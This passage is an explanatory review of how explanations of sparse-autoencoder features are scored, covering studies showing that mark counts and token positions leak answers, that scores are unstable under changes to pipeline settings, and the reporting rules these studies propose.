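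Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation, and all three scores agree to some extent with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of explanations for 81 features and found Spearman correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Counting the marks

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well simple rules score on such tests. These explanation-free rules can use token positions, the marks, and which passage a token belongs to, but not the explanation or the passage's words.

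The main data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of features and the results of scoring runs. Chen used 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 positives, which are 17-token passages that activate the feature, and five negatives, which don't.

The software marks tokens differently in positive and negative passages. In a positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the passage. A negative has no active tokens, so the software chooses tokens at random. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. That average includes tokens too weakly active to be marked in a positive, so negatives usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for positives.

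Suppose a positive has activations of 8 and 2 on two tokens and 0 on the rest. Only the first token gets a mark, because 2 is less than 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If all the positives are like this, they average two active tokens, so each negative gets two marks. In one stored run, for feature 24047, every positive has one mark and every negative has two.

The count rule answers "yes" unless an item has the same number of marks as the negatives. In this run, it accepts a passage with one mark and rejects a passage with two, so it gets all 25 items right without using any of the words in the text. Across all the runs, it rejects every negative and wrongly rejects only about 6% of the positives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

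Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the activations and the scoring software's code. To check the reconstruction, Chen ran a published version of that software on 2,030 stored runs. It produced the same marks as the reconstruction for every item and reproduced the stored order of the items, which depends on how many marks the negatives have. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can tell which version it used, but a mark count off by one would have changed the order in 82% of the runs.

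A fairer objection is that the count rule needs the negatives' number of marks, which the scorers don't have. Chen therefore tried rules that use only the unlabelled marks. One accepts an item if it has fewer marks than the run's largest count, and another if its marks form one unbroken span.

| | Original 500 features | 500 held-out features | 27 Gemma runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count rule, given the negatives' number | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
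| Fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Stored language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

Chen found the second and third rules after seeing the original results, so their scores in the first column may be inflated. A third attempt, which accepted items that differed from the run's most common count, scored only 0.173. Chen froze the two successful rules and registered the test before running it on the held-out features, where both rules again beat the stored scorers.

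The Gemma runs, which cover 12 features of a larger language model, do not settle the comparison. The rule based on the largest count was ahead by 0.044, but the 95% interval ran from −0.134 to 0.171. That rule also uses the marks from the whole run, while the scorers see only five items at a time.

Other software has different flaws. The current version of EleutherAI's program, delphi, marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every negative but in only 4.3% of positives. On items that Chen built by following its code, rejecting every passage with a mark there gave a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses detection and shows passages without marks, so these rules don't apply to it.

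### The most that marks alone can give

The best possible score for a rule that uses only the marks depends on how different the marks on positives and negatives are. For each pattern of marks s, let p₊(s) be the share of positives that have it, p₋(s) the share of negatives, and g(s) the probability that the rule answers "yes". If the rule accepts a share q₊ of the positives and q₋ of the negatives, then

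balanced accuracy = ½ × (q₊ + 1 − q₋) = ½ × (1 + q₊ − q₋)

q₊ − q₋ = sum over s of g(s) × (p₊(s) − p₋(s))

The sum is largest if the rule says "yes" to every pattern that is more common among positives and "no" to every other pattern. It then adds up all the positive differences, which gives the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. No rule can do better, so

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

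For example, suppose 70% of positives have one mark, 20% have two and 10% have three, while 10% of negatives have one, 20% have two and 70% have three. Having exactly one mark is the only outcome more common among positives, so TV is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and the best rule that counts marks scores 0.8. For feature 24047, no positive has the same number of marks as a negative, so TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible. If positives and negatives had the same distribution of mark counts, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5.

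### Cropped passages and sorted files

Token position can also reveal the answers to simulation items. Neuronpedia cuts each 17-token passage around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle (ninth) token in 91.3% of the activating passages. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gave an average pooled correlation of 0.732. On Chen's first 50 features, this rule scored higher than both simulators that Chen tested on the same passages.

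Another cue comes from the standard practice of mixing passages that strongly activate a feature with random ones. Suppose one passage has activations of 0, 6 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 0. A predictor that gives every token its passage's true average, 2 or 0, does not identify which token is active, but its correlation across all six tokens is 0.45.

Chen applied this predictor to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from the data that OpenAI released. It scored 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. That score is an upper limit for predictions that are constant within each passage, but the predictor can't be used in practice because it requires the true activations. However, OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first, and predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest scored 0.227. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the file order.

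Credit for picking out the right passages isn't necessarily undeserved, since a good explanation should help with that. The problem is that a pooled score doesn't show how much of it came from finding the right passage and how much from finding the right token. Chen therefore splits it into two parts:

r = part from differences within passages + part from differences between passages

Only the first part requires knowing which tokens in a passage are more active than others.

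### Whether the scorers used the cues

If a rule beats a scorer, the score could have been earned without the explanation, but the scorer may not have earned it that way. Chen looked for signs that the two main stored scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, had used the marks. Within the same run, Gemini accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. These passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same items fell by only 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither scorer was less likely to accept positives with as many marks as the negatives had, so neither seems to have counted marks.

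Removing the cue gives a more direct test. Chen gave each negative the marks of a positive of the same length, which cut the count rule's score from 0.969 to 0.499. In a new run of the same Llama model, the score changed by −0.001 (interval −0.005 to 0.003). Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead, and its score rose by 0.028. A quarter of Gemma's responses were in the wrong format, so that result is less reliable.

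There is also no evidence that the cues changed a published ranking. Chen checked one published comparison, in which an SAE with 131,000 latents had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and one with 16,000 had 0.73. The count rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed it would have narrowed the published gap. When Llama rescored both SAEs, removing the mark cue changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama scored the larger SAE slightly lower with either set of marks, and neither gap was statistically significant. Because Llama did not reproduce the published ranking, the test is weak evidence about what produced that ranking.

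Chen also used simulations by Jev, a commercial typed decision model, to test whether cropping changes how features rank. Across 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores, but 0.73 with Jev's own scores on passages without the cropping cue. By the criterion Chen set in advance, these results did not show that cropping distorted the ranking.

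The test may not be sensitive enough to detect such distortion. Chen planted a cue by repeating the middle token, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. However, the cue barely changed the ranking, so we still don't know whether the test would detect a real reordering.

Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478) than on the uncued ones (0.331), which could look like an effect of cropping. To separate cropping from length, Chen cut passages around the same 43 features in four ways:

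| | Peak in the middle | Peak at a random position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 tokens | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| 64 tokens | 0.380 | 0.385 |

Jev scored higher on short passages, but placing the peak in the middle made almost no difference. Jev apparently didn't use the available cropping cue.

A scorer trained on such passages might use the cropping cue. Chen trained a small network to predict active tokens from Neuronpedia's passages and explanations, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, so most of the score was available without the explanation. This doesn't isolate the cropping cue, because the network could use the words of the passage as well as the positions.

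### Natural text and shuffled explanations

The shuffled-explanation control tests whether a scorer uses the explanation by replacing each feature's explanation with another feature's and checking whether the score falls. EleutherAI included a similar comparison with random explanations in 2024.

Chen combined it with passages that don't reveal where the peak is. For each of 49 features, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text. About half were cut so that an active token fell at a random position in the passage, and the rest were cut at random. The middle-token rule scored 0.003 on these passages. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one, and its score was higher with the real one for 46 of the 49 features. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences within passages. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the real explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled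 one.

Both models must therefore have used the explanations. Jev also beat the predictor that is given each passage's true average activation (0.166), but this result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

### The proposed reporting rule

Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best explanation-free rule on the same items. A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

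score with the real explanation > best explanation-free rule ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

The rules must be chosen in advance, since anyone who tries enough of them will find one that does well by chance.

The first comparison tests whether the level of a score is meaningful, and the stored fuzzing scores fail it. But the two conditions can give the wrong answer about whether a scorer uses the explanation. Suppose the best rule scores 0.969. A scorer that gets 0.975 with the real explanation and 0.965 with a shuffled one passes, although the explanation hardly affects its score. If another scorer's score drops from 0.85 to 0.50 when the explanation is shuffled, it clearly depends on the explanation but still fails. Jev's results on Neuronpedia's passages resemble this second example. It scored below the middle-token rule, but shuffling the explanation reduced its score to only 6%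 of its original value. Reporting the rule's score alongside the scorer's results with real and shuffled explanations would avoid both mistakes.

Chen also recommends three changes to the tests:

- Cut passages at random positions, and include the special token that marks the start of a text when computing activations. Without it, recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when it was included.
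- Draw the marks on negatives from the same distribution as the marks on positives.
- For simulation, report the part of the score that comes from differences within passages.

### Explanations that are too broad

A scorer that reads the explanation can still give a bad one a high score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring formulas by changing the labels that mark which inputs fit an explanation. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of inputs labeled as fitting by adding random ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A good formula should then give a lower score.

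Balanced accuracy often fails this test for rare features. Suppose a feature is active in 10 of 1,000 passages, and an explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the passages that fit the explanation are false positives, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.995 because it fits all 10 active passages and only 10 of the 990 inactive ones. The correlation between the explanation's predictions and the feature's activity would be 0.70, compared with 1 for a perfect explanation.

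In experiments on real networks, the extra labels noticeably lowered balanced accuracy for only 54% of neurons, but lowered the ordinary correlation for 99.9%. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as is usual in simulation scoring, it fell noticeably for only 60% of neurons. A shuffled-explanation control would not reveal this weakness, because a shuffled explanation is usually completely wrong, not just too broad.

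### How pipeline settings move the scores

Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of SAEs from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one setting at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

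An ICC near 1 means each feature keeps about the same score when the setting changes. If it is near 0, a feature's score under one setting is almost no help in predicting its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
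| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

A score should not change when texts are redrawn at random from the same collection, though it can legitimately change with a different collection, since a feature may mean one thing in computer code and another in encyclopedia articles. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

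Some simulation results seem to vary more than ordinary sampling noise would explain. On Pythia, the average score over about 240 features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the features varied independently, chance would typically move this average by only about 0.02, so something must have shifted the scores of many features together. The printed simulation prompt also calls for one number per text instead of one per token, so the score may differ slightly from the one Bills and colleagues introduced.

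van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to wording more than to meaning. Another explanation is that their fuzzing test measured very little. The average fuzzing score on Pythia was between 0.53 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and features that all score near chance can't keep a stable ranking. The same language model also wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which may have made simulation and detection look less sensitive to wording than they are.

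The settings together accounted for more variance than the SAE design did, for every score and both models. The design's largest share was 15% in the full results table, although the main text gives 11%. On Pythia, the biggest difference between two SAE designs was 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 in fuzzing. So a small gap between SAEs from different papers could easily come from the settings. In Chen's experiment, rerunning the same Llama model on the same fuzzing items raised its average from 0.812 to 0.861, which is more than the published gap of 0.03 between the two SAEs.

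van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with new random draws before comparing SAEs, and treating scores with an ICC below 0.5 with caution. They also ask researchers to report the texts, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. Repetition would not expose the cues that Chen found, however, because a cue that is present in every run adds no variance.
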